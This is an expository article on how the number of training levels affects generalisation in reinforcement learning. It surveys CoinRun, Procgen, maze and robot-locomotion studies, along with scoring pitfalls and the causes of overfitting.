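# How the number of training environments limits generalisation in reinforcement learning

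## Training environments, held-out levels and how generalisation is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually train the agent on a fixed set of environments, such as a few hundred levels of a video game, and hope it will also cope with new ones, but often it doesn't. An agent can master every training level and still play new levels of the same game badly, and the problem tends to get worse as the number of training levels falls. Most of the evidence comes from procedurally generated games, in which software builds each level from a random number, so experimenters can choose exactly how many levels the agent sees. Since 2025, researchers have also studied how the number of training tasks affects generalisation in language models.

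### The learning problem

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to every action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with later rewards discounted a little. A value function V(s) predicts the return from state s onwards. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy and the value function.

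Most of the experiments on game levels use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and compares what followed each action with what the value function had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. PPO then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the rest. Repeated passes over the same data can push the policy too far, so PPO tracks the ratio r between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

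min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by moving r more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favours. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, where one task brought the average below zero. The trained policy still outputs probabilities rather than a single choice, which matters a good deal for scoring.

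### A game as a family of environments

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of reinforcement learning research has tested agents on the same environment they trained in. Discussing unseen environments requires a collection of environments, and the standard way to describe one is the contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) takes website visitors as its motivating example. A visitor's age, location and device affect their response to the site and stay the same throughout a visit.

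Their definition has a set of contexts C and a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The MDPs share the same states and actions. Kirk and colleagues also let the context control what the agent sees. In a procedurally generated game, the context is the level seed, the random number from which the software builds the level, and it stays fixed throughout an episode. The context can also be a physical quantity, such as the friction coefficient in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025). Nearby friction coefficients give similar physics, but the levels built from seeds 41 and 42 need be no more alike than those from any other two seeds.

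J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c. Training draws n contexts from a distribution p(c), and the agent tries to maximise the average of J(π, c) over them. The experimenter wants a high average over new draws from p(c). A high training average doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that can tell the n contexts apart may learn a separate solution for each. Hallak and colleagues note that an agent can always do this when the contexts are finite in number and visible to it.

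The definition does not guarantee that any amount of training will carry over to new environments, because the environments in a family could have nothing useful in common. Kirk and colleagues conclude that every generalisation problem needs some further assumption about structure. The main assumption in the game studies is that training and test levels come from the same distribution. Chapman and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the test contexts lie outside the training range, and to do so they assume that the dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with the context.

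### Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that became the first widely used test bed whose levels could be counted. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward is a coin at the far right. Obstacles in between kill it on contact. Each seed always produces the same level, so a training set of 200 seeds contains exactly 200 levels.

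Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 such games. In miner, the agent digs through dirt for diamonds while boulders fall. In heist, it collects coloured keys in a maze to reach a gem behind locks. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter. The generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Every game has the same 15 actions and shows the agent a 64 × 64 colour picture. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable. They designed the games to depend mainly on visual recognition and motor control, with little need for memory.

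Procgen has two standard protocols for measuring generalisation. On the hard setting, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 GPU-hours per game in 2020. On the easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which took about 3 GPU-hours. Both test on the full distribution of levels, which includes the training levels but is so large that repeats hardly matter. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately chose 500 levels, close to the point where they saw generalisation begin, which leaves plenty of room for methods to show an improvement.

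Papers use the word "environment" to mean different things. Cobbe and colleagues use it for a whole game, so Procgen has 16 environments, each with a practically endless supply of levels. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it means the MDP of one context, which in Procgen would be a single level. Work on language models generally uses a larger unit. In *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), an environment consists of a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting arrays or solving Sudoku, and a program that checks the answers. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 database-backed environments for tool use, with 10,000 tasks in total.

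Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, say the term "environment scaling" is overloaded and propose reserving it for adding new rules of interaction (new actions, dynamics, observations or feedback). They class new goals or starting conditions under unchanged rules as new tasks. By that definition most Procgen levels are tasks, since a new CoinRun level rearranges the platforms but keeps the same physics. The amount of variety in one study's 400 environments is therefore not comparable to that in another study's 400 levels.

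### Three scores

Zero-shot test performance is the average return on unseen levels, with no further training. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen ones.

Raw returns cannot be averaged across games, because a good score is 10 in heist and above 60 in easy starpilot. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each game's return R as

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

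and average the results over the 16 games to get the mean normalised return. For R_min they trained a policy with its observations masked out, to find what an agent can score blind. R_max is the highest possible score where they could compute it or estimate it from many levels. Starpilot and fruitbot have no obvious practical maximum, so there R_max is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps.

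In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. The coin is the only reward, so this R_min implies that a blind agent reaches it in about half the levels. A raw return of 7.5 out of 10 therefore normalises to only 0.5. The constants also depend on the difficulty setting, so a return of 3 in Heist normalises to 0.13 on hard and −0.08 on easy.

### Why a small gap can mislead

Researchers often report the gap between training and test scores because it seems to isolate generalisation from other factors. Kirk and colleagues make the best case for it. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot with tuning and with the task, and benchmark games differ from the intended real uses. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new setting might therefore reasonably prefer one with a lower test score and a small gap, since its training results better predict how it will perform afterwards.

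A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero between its training and test scores. A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse on its training levels without changing its test score. In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found small gaps only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test performance first and using the gap as a supplementary measure.

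A raw test score also does not show how much of it an agent could get by chance. Keshari (September 2026) measured this chance score for eight Procgen games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* He trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, and tested them on 100 unseen levels. He then ran a policy that picks uniformly at random among the 15 actions on the same levels, using the same test procedure. Its average return is the random floor.

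Keshari also scored every agent under both sampling and greedy selection. Under sampling, the agent draws each action from its policy's probabilities, as it did in training. Under greedy selection, it always takes the most probable action. The average returns were as follows:

| Game | Random floor, unseen levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled, unseen levels | Gap (sampled) | Greedy, unseen levels |
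|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | 25.79 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 3.19 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 0.60 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 2.28 |
| heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

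The gap alone doesn't show how well an agent generalises. It is nearly the same in miner (1.55) and heist (1.54), but in miner the agent scores 5.1 times the floor on unseen levels, so it has clearly learned something that transfers. In heist, its score on unseen levels is statistically indistinguishable from random play. Each heist level gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the scores mean that the trained agent finishes about 29% of unseen levels and the random one about 32%.

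The same miner networks that beat chance fivefold when they sample actions fall below chance in all six runs when they act greedily, always taking the most probable action. Their gap still drops from 1.55 to 0.61, which would look like an improvement if the gap were the only measure. Keshari thinks it plausible that a greedy agent gets stuck repeating a failing move that a random agent would eventually escape. He also tested whether duplicate actions were to blame. Several of the 15 actions have identical effects in many games, so a policy may split its preference for one move across several buttons and choose a less preferred move instead. Adding those probabilities together before choosing did not fix the greedy scores. Greedy selection did better than sampling in fruitbot, so there is no general correction for converting scores from one rule to the other.

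Longer training does not necessarily improve performance on unseen levels. When Keshari ran heist for 25 million steps, the sampled score on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, far above the floor of 3.54 for those levels. The score on unseen levels went from 2.88 to 3.00, still no better than chance, so the gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which changes the batch size and the number of updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time. It does show that an agent can improve a great deal on 200 training levels without getting better at new ones.

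These agents were weak by Procgen standards, with a mean normalised test score of 0.19 over the eight games. Six runs per game are also too few to settle unclear cases such as bigfish and bossfight, where agents scored above the random floor on average but not reliably enough to pass Keshari's statistical test. Still, the heist result is probably not peculiar to his set-up, because he reads Cobbe and colleagues' original easy-mode curve for unseen heist levels as ending near 2, no higher than his random floor.

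Keshari examined the released evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the kind PPO trains). Nine of these never explicitly choose sampling for evaluation but inherit it from a default or from the training loop. Six projects, including Procgen's own baseline, the image-augmentation method RAD and the observation-mixing method mixreg, report a running average over recent episodes during training, which combines results from several successive versions of the policy. Every project uses matching procedures for its training and test scores, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. Comparisons between these methods therefore still hold, but the scores are for agents that sample, and a greedy version of the same agent might do much better or much worse.

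A Procgen result is best judged by the test score, the gap and the floor together. If the test score is at the floor, the gap measures only how well the agent learned its training levels. If the test score is far above the floor, the agent can have transferred a lot despite a large gap. In Keshari's longer fruitbot runs, for example, the gap was 5.92, but the agents scored 20.96 on unseen levels against a floor of −2.66. Few published results include a measured floor, but a fair substitute is the zero point of the normalised return, R_min, which is the score of a policy that cannot see the screen. On unseen levels, R_min was higher than the random-play score in all eight games, so it is the stricter reference. In dodgeball, agents beat random play but scored −0.02 on the normalised scale, slightly worse than the blind policy.

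## Test performance measured against the number of training levels

The most direct way to find out how many levels an agent needs is to train separate copies of it on increasingly large sets of levels and test each copy on new ones. OpenAI researchers did this with CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

### The CoinRun curve

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares agents trained under nine conditions. In eight of them, the agent trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth had no limit, so practically every episode brought a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, which is roughly 2.5 million episodes at an average of about 100 steps each. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each of them about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 played each about 160 times. (OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the paper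 that agents see each level "thousands to millions" of times, which is too many for this number of steps.) All the agents had the same amount of experience, and only its variety differed, so a shortage of data can't explain a poor test score at 100 levels.

The researchers repeated everything five times with freshly drawn training sets, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They also compared two image-processing networks: Nature-CNN, a three-layer network common in work on Atari games, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The scores are percentages of levels solved:

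| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
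| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

IMPALA-CNN's score on unseen levels (last column) falls by half a point when the number of training levels is cut from 16,000 to 8,000, and by another 1.4 points when it is cut to 4,000. Below 4,000, each halving lowers the score by roughly 5 or 6 points, however many levels remain. The three halvings from 4,000 to 500 lower it by 5.0, 6.1 and 4.6 points, and the fivefold cut from 500 to 100 lowers it by 13.7, or about 5.9 per halving. The differences among these larger losses are probably noise, because scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to about 2 points.

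In a low-diversity regime, the training set is small enough that removing levels clearly lowers the test score. The effect of removing a given proportion of levels depends on how many there were to begin with. Keeping a quarter of the levels lowers IMPALA-CNN's test score by 1.9 points if the full set has 16,000 levels and by 11 points if it has 4,000.

IMPALA-CNN's training scores give almost no indication of how it performs on new levels. It solves between 97.7% and 99.4% of its training levels at every set size, but with 100 training levels it solves only 66.6% of new ones. Even that figure probably overstates how well the agent generalises, since a blind policy solves about half the levels in Procgen's later version of CoinRun. The 2018 version was easier because it painted the character's velocity onto the image, but if a blind policy scored about the same there, training on 100 levels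 closed only about a third of the gap between blind and perfect play.

With 100 training levels, the smaller network, Nature-CNN, does as well on the test as IMPALA-CNN, although the paper's text describes IMPALA-CNN as better on every training set. With 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN leads by 17.5 points. It does slightly better with 500 levels than Nature-CNN does with 4,000, and with 2,000 it matches Nature-CNN trained on unlimited levels. A better network can therefore reduce the number of levels needed to reach a given test performance, but in this experiment it did not help when there were only 100.

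Nature-CNN's gap between training and test scores shrinks from 32.7 points at 100 levels to 11.8 at 4,000. But nearly half of that change comes from the training score, which falls by 9 points because the network can no longer fit all its levels in the time available.

### Mazes, and the wider set of Procgen games

The number 4,000 is specific to CoinRun and this agent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* also covers RandomMazes, in which the agent looks for a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. Because the agent has to remember where it has been, the researchers added a memory component (an LSTM) to IMPALA-CNN. They again trained for 256 million steps, with three runs for each number of training mazes.

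The agents solved 68.1% of unseen mazes after training on 1,000 levels, 77.8% with 4,000, 87.5% with 16,000 and 93.1% with 32,000. The curve flattens only after that, reaching 97.7% with 64,000 levels and 99.1% with 128,000, which is practically the same as with no limit. With 16,000 training levels, the gap was still nearly 12 points for mazes, compared with 0.3 for CoinRun.

However, each halving from 64,000 mazes down to 1,000 lowers test performance by about 5 percentage points on average, close to the figure for IMPALA-CNN in CoinRun. The difference is that the decline begins at about 16 times as many levels in the maze game as in CoinRun. Two games are too few to establish a general rule, and the percentages depend on how many easy levels each game contains.

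Mazes look far simpler than CoinRun, yet they need many more levels, and the reason is not obvious. The researchers found similar overfitting with smaller images, so image size is probably not the cause. They suspect the need for memory, and say it is unclear how well LSTMs suit the task. Their experiments don't separate the effect of memory from that of the enormous number of possible maze layouts, each of which needs its own route.

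Cobbe and colleagues then ran the same kind of experiment on all 16 Procgen games. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels at the hard setting, with four runs for each set size. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Procgen's standard training sets of 200 and 500 levels are therefore well below the number needed to close the gap in most of the games.

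Simpler worlds need fewer levels. MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds in which the agent opens doors, moves objects and looks for a target. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) plotted training and test returns for four MiniGrid tasks and found that about 1,000 levels were enough to close the gap between them. They compared these plots with Cobbe and colleagues' curves for the Procgen games ninja and climber, which they estimated need more than 10,000 levels, and attributed the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels. That is plausible, but the MiniGrid agents also learned partly by imitation, had an extra reward for exploring and trained for only 10 to 20 million steps, so the tenfold difference can't all be attributed to the games.

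The length of training also matters, because an agent needs time to overfit. Keshari's starpilot agents all trained on 200 levels. They had no measurable generalisation gap after 8 million steps but a clear one (2.11) in the runs of 25 million, although those runs also used more parallel copies of the game. The number of levels a game needs therefore depends on the agent and the training budget.

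### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so the training score tends to fall as the set grows. Reinforcement learning agents often show the opposite once the set is large enough. The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with several coins scattered over a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns 9 more. The agents trained for 2 billion steps, with three runs per set size, and got the following average returns:

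| Training levels | Training levels, return | Unseen levels, return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training return drops from 14.0 to 10.4 as the training set grows to 1,600 levels, then rises to 16.0 as it grows further. An agent trained on unlimited levels, which never sees the same level twice, scores higher than an agent trained on the same 100 levels for 2 billion steps.

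*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the rise to an implicit curriculum. Randomly generated levels differ in difficulty, so a large set contains many easy ones. The agent earns its first rewards on these, and if what it learns also works on slightly harder levels, it can progress to harder ones without anyone arranging the levels in order. This process depends on skills carrying over between training levels, so it doesn't help an agent that has learned a separate solution for each level. This dependence would also explain the dip in the middle of the table, since 1,600 levels may be too many to memorise in the time available and too few to teach the agent a general way of playing.

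Cobbe and colleagues found that training scores in many of the Procgen games rose once the number of training levels passed some threshold. They offer the same explanation and add that variety makes exploration easier. An agent that learns by trial and error has to find a reward by chance before it can learn anything, and it may never find one on a single difficult level. To show this, they picked one hard level in each of eight games, including heist, maze and CoinRun, and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight games.

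That result fits the explanation but doesn't quite establish it, because Cobbe and colleagues chose those levels for being hard to explore. A more direct test would keep the number of levels fixed and change only the mix of easy and hard ones. The CoinRun-Platforms scores also come from agents that were still improving. With unlimited levels, training took about 6 billion steps to converge, at an average of about 20 points. Some of the rise in the table may therefore come from agents with more levels learning faster, and the scores at 2 billion steps don't show how much of the advantage would last with further training.

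The gap between training and test performance can close long before extra levels stop being useful. In CoinRun-Platforms, the gap is down to 0.3 points at 6,400 training levels, but the return on unseen levels rises from 11.4 at that point to 15.9 with unlimited training levels, an increase of about 40%. In CoinRun and RandomMazes, extra levels add little after the gap closes, because the agents already solve nearly every level by then.

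### The overfitting studies of 2018

CoinRun followed several smaller studies from earlier in 2018, which set out to check how far scores on training environments could be trusted.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) covers training on very few levels. Agents trained on one human-designed level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level, but often did worse than a random policy on other levels. Training on four levels instead of one raised test scores only slightly.

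*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) was an early study to plot test performance against the number of training levels. Agents moved around grid mazes, where they had to collect two good objects, avoid two bad ones and then take a key that ended the episode. The best possible score was 2.1, and agents lost a point if they ran out of time. In the simplest version, an empty 9 × 9 room, agents with convolutional networks scored −0.1 on unseen levels after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Their score on the training levels was 2.1 in all four cases. These figures are averages of the three runs with the highest training scores out of 20, so they leave out the runs that failed to learn.

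The number of levels needed again depended on the task. In a harder version, with walls forming long corridors, agents needed more than 1,000 levels before their test scores came close to their training scores. The paper's appendix lists 100 levels as enough for the empty room, but this is hard to reconcile with the score of 1.2 out of 2.1 at 100 levels. Judging by the scores, the number needed is closer to 1,000.

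The same researchers measured how much an agent can memorise. In each training level they gave every object an even chance of having its reward reversed, and they kept those rewards the same each time the level was repeated. An object could therefore be good in one level and bad in another. An agent can do well on such levels only by remembering which objects are good in each one, which doesn't help it in a new maze. The convolutional agents still scored the full 2.1 on 100 of these levels, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. If a network can memorise about a thousand levels with arbitrary rewards, a near-perfect training score on a few hundred ordinary levels is poor evidence of general skill.

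Some researchers had hoped to detect memorisation without a separate test set by adding random disturbances to the training levels. One popular method occasionally repeats the agent's previous action, which ruins any fixed sequence of moves. When Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tried this on agents trained on 10 levels, the agents kept their high scores, even though they failed badly on new mazes. The method failed to detect the memorisation because the agents had memorised what to do in each position rather than a sequence of moves, so they could recover when pushed a step off course.

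In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of training seeds in simulated control problems. A seed in these problems usually changes only the starting position or the location of a goal, which is much less than it changes in a game, so fewer seeds are needed. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better. Agents were tested on 100 unseen seeds, and most of the improvement came from increasing the number of training seeds from one to five. They scored −101.1 after training on one seed, −74.6 on two, −52.8 on five, −53.7 on ten and −49.7 on 100.

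Small changes to a task could greatly increase the number of training seeds needed to avoid overfitting. The researchers made a version of Thrower with five randomly placed boxes, only one of which counted, and told the agent which one. Agents then overfitted even with 100 training seeds. The type of observation also mattered. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers saw no overfitting when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clear overfitting when it received images of them instead. They also built a task from ordinary image collections, in which the agent uncovers a hidden picture piece by piece and must identify what it shows. In that task, a gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 images.

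Taken with CoinRun and RandomMazes, these studies put the number of training environments needed anywhere from about five to more than 60,000.

### Curves with newer agents

Most of the detailed curves date from 2018 to 2020, in large part because they take so much compute to produce. A run took about 24 GPU-hours on 2020 hardware, so one point on the curve for all 16 Procgen games, with four runs per game, took around 1,500 GPU-hours. Cobbe and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat the full experiment regularly, so they recommended a single training set of fixed size, a protocol researchers still use. Andres and colleagues trained on 200 levels in their Procgen experiments to match earlier work, but noted that this might be too few for the best generalisation. The Procgen tests in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*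 (2026) also use 200 levels on the easy setting.

Using a fixed number of training levels makes methods easy to compare, but the comparison may not hold at other numbers. Anyone who had compared the two CoinRun networks at only 100 training levels would have concluded that the choice of network made no difference.

*Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced Skipper, an agent that plans its way to a goal through intermediate checkpoints, and compared it with a baseline that learns to act without planning. With 20 runs per data point, both did better on unfamiliar tasks as the number of training tasks grew. The baseline performed similarly to Skipper only when it got a new task in every episode. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same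 comparison, points out that an endless supply of new tasks is rarely available outside a simulator. Planning seems to have reduced the number of training tasks Skipper needed, but with only one, Skipper performed poorly even on that task because the part that proposes checkpoints had no variation to learn from.

The largest recent curve plots performance against the number of robot bodies instead of levels. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with different proportions, joints and ranges of movement, split about equally between humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. A fifth of the robots were held out for testing, and training used between 5% and 100% of the rest. Increasing the share from 5% to 100% could double the reward on unseen robots of the same type. For four-legged and six-legged robots, the improvement levelled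 off at around 100 bodies. Humanoids, which are less stable and harder to control, were still improving when the full training set was used.

This experiment differs somewhat from the CoinRun one. The researchers first used PPO to train a separate expert for every robot and then trained one general policy to imitate the experts, so the number of bodies varies only in the imitation stage. Each expert also supplied the same number of demonstrations, so the total amount of data grew with the number of bodies. To account for this, the researchers also added data for a small, fixed set of bodies and found that this helped less on unseen robots than adding bodies did. Zeng and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models and cite the Procgen curves as a precedent.

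## Why agents trained on few levels fail on new ones

The curves show how far test performance falls when an agent has too few training levels, but not why. Researchers have found several causes, and more than one can affect the same agent. Separating them is useful because some disappear with enough levels, while a different algorithm can reduce others without more levels.

### Missing coverage

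A small training set leaves out parts of the game. If a feature, such as a certain arrangement of platforms, occurs in a share p of all levels, the chance that none of n randomly drawn training levels contains it is (1 − p)^n. For a feature found in 0.5% of levels, that chance is about 8% with 500 training levels, 29% with 250, and 53% with 125. No algorithm can teach an agent about a feature that never appears in training, although skills from other levels may happen to carry over.

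However, a feature that appears in only 0.5% of levels can cause failure on at most 0.5% of new levels. About 61% of training sets of 100 levels would lack it, so on average it would raise the failure rate on new levels by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the CoinRun experiment, IMPALA-CNN failed a third of new levels after training on 100. It would take about 110 separate features this rare to explain that failure rate.

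CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, and the important ones are common. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, made the game's buzzsaws invisible to a well-trained agent, which then failed 32% of levels by running into them. At least 32% of levels must therefore contain a buzzsaw, so a random set of 100 levels almost certainly includes some that do.

Most of what a small set of CoinRun levels lacks must be combinations of familiar objects, such as a buzzsaw just beyond a wide gap. There are a huge number of these combinations, and each is rare. An agent that has learned to deal with gaps and buzzsaws separately may manage a new combination, but one that has learned what to do at each point of 100 particular levels probably won't. The test score therefore depends on what the agent learned from its levels as well as on what they contained.

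### Memorised levels and false cues

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) proved in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a small training set also rewards memorisation. They treat each level as deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. In a new level, the agent has to allow for whatever may lie beyond the edge of the screen, but in a training level it can recognise the level from what it has seen so far and act on what is coming. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which a player who has memorised a level races through it without slowing down for hazards.

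A policy based only on the state of the game can provably score lower on the training levels than one that also identifies the level. Training for the highest reward therefore favours memorising levels over learning a policy that generalises whenever the two conflict. The advantage of memorising shrinks as the number of training levels grows, because outcomes averaged over many levels approach the game's real probabilities.

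An agent can identify a level by its background or by its layout, for example if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. The layout is harder to deal with because, when the screen shows only part of a level, the agent may need to remember the parts it has passed to know where it is. An algorithm therefore can't simply discard information about the layout.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied visual cues that have no effect on how a game works. Its first example is Sonic the Hedgehog, with 47 training levels and 11 test levels, where the agent earns reward by moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score display, timer, clouds and background textures. These all change as the character advances, so in a familiar level they show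 how far it has got.

An agent that saw only the score display still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the display with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the improvement is probably real. But it is only about 10%, and the agents remained far below their training score, so the display accounts for a small part of their failure on new levels.

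To isolate such cues, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the observations change between levels. Each observation combines f(s), which presents the state s the same way in every level, with g(s), which presents it in a way that varies between levels. The physics and rewards stay the same, so any drop in performance on new levels must come from the observations.

In the simplest version, a linear control problem, an agent with one training level can choose the right action from f alone, from g alone, or from any weighted mixture of the two. All of these policies get the same training score, but only the one that ignores g works on new levels. In a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent from a random starting point provably leaves some weight on g, so a generalisation gap is unavoidable. In experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of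 dimensions in g, which suggests that a detailed picture gives an agent more to overfit to than a simple one.

They also trained 16 image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen of them got the full score of 10 on the training levels, but their scores on unseen levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Networks can evidently fit the same levels equally well in very different ways.

Agents can be trained to ignore irrelevant parts of the picture, but Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that a learned filter can itself overfit and remove the wrong things in a new level. Their agent divides the picture into patches and decides for each pair of patches whether information may pass between them. A penalty during training keeps about 5% of the routes through the network open. In the first layer, each decision depends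 only on the two patches involved, so an unfamiliar object elsewhere on the screen can't affect it.

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of ten Procgen games, with ten runs per game. The average returns in dodgeball and maze were as follows:

| Agent | Dodgeball, training levels | Dodgeball, unseen levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 6.9 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
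| Attention over patches, no filter | 5.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Attention with a learned pixel filter | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Attention limited to few routes | 13.2 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers expected the limit to help more in dodgeball, where the agent mostly needs to watch its immediate surroundings, than in maze. Finding a route through a maze requires seeing nearly the whole picture, including walls that also identify the level. In maze, the agent still learned its 200 training levels almost perfectly and did little better than the others on new ones. The dodgeball result is impressive, but the training score also more than doubled compared with unfiltered attention, so some of the gain comes from learning the game better in general rather than from ignoring false cues.

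### The value function

In games with image observations, PPO's policy usually shares most of its network with the value function used to judge the policy's actions. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that this sharing leads the policy to overfit.

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" compares two levels from the Procgen game Ninja. Both open with the same arrangement of character, platform and bombs, against different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the end, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. The opening positions are therefore worth about 10 × 0.999^24 = 9.76 and 10 × 0.999^50 = 9.51.

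The two opening pictures show nothing relevant to play that explains the difference in value, because the rest of each level is off the screen. To predict both values correctly, the network has to tell the levels apart by something else, such as the background colour. The policy uses the same internal features, so it can come to depend on that colour too. The difference in value is small here, but levels also vary in how likely the agent is to finish them, which can make their values differ much more.

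To test the argument, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels did better on the test but predicted values less accurately, whereas within a single environment, better agents tend to have more accurate value functions. They also took 200 levels that all the agents had trained on and compared the values each agent predicted for the opening screens. In climber, jumper and ninja, these predictions became more alike as the number of training levels grew. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a larger training set could make values harder to predict and separately make the policy more general.

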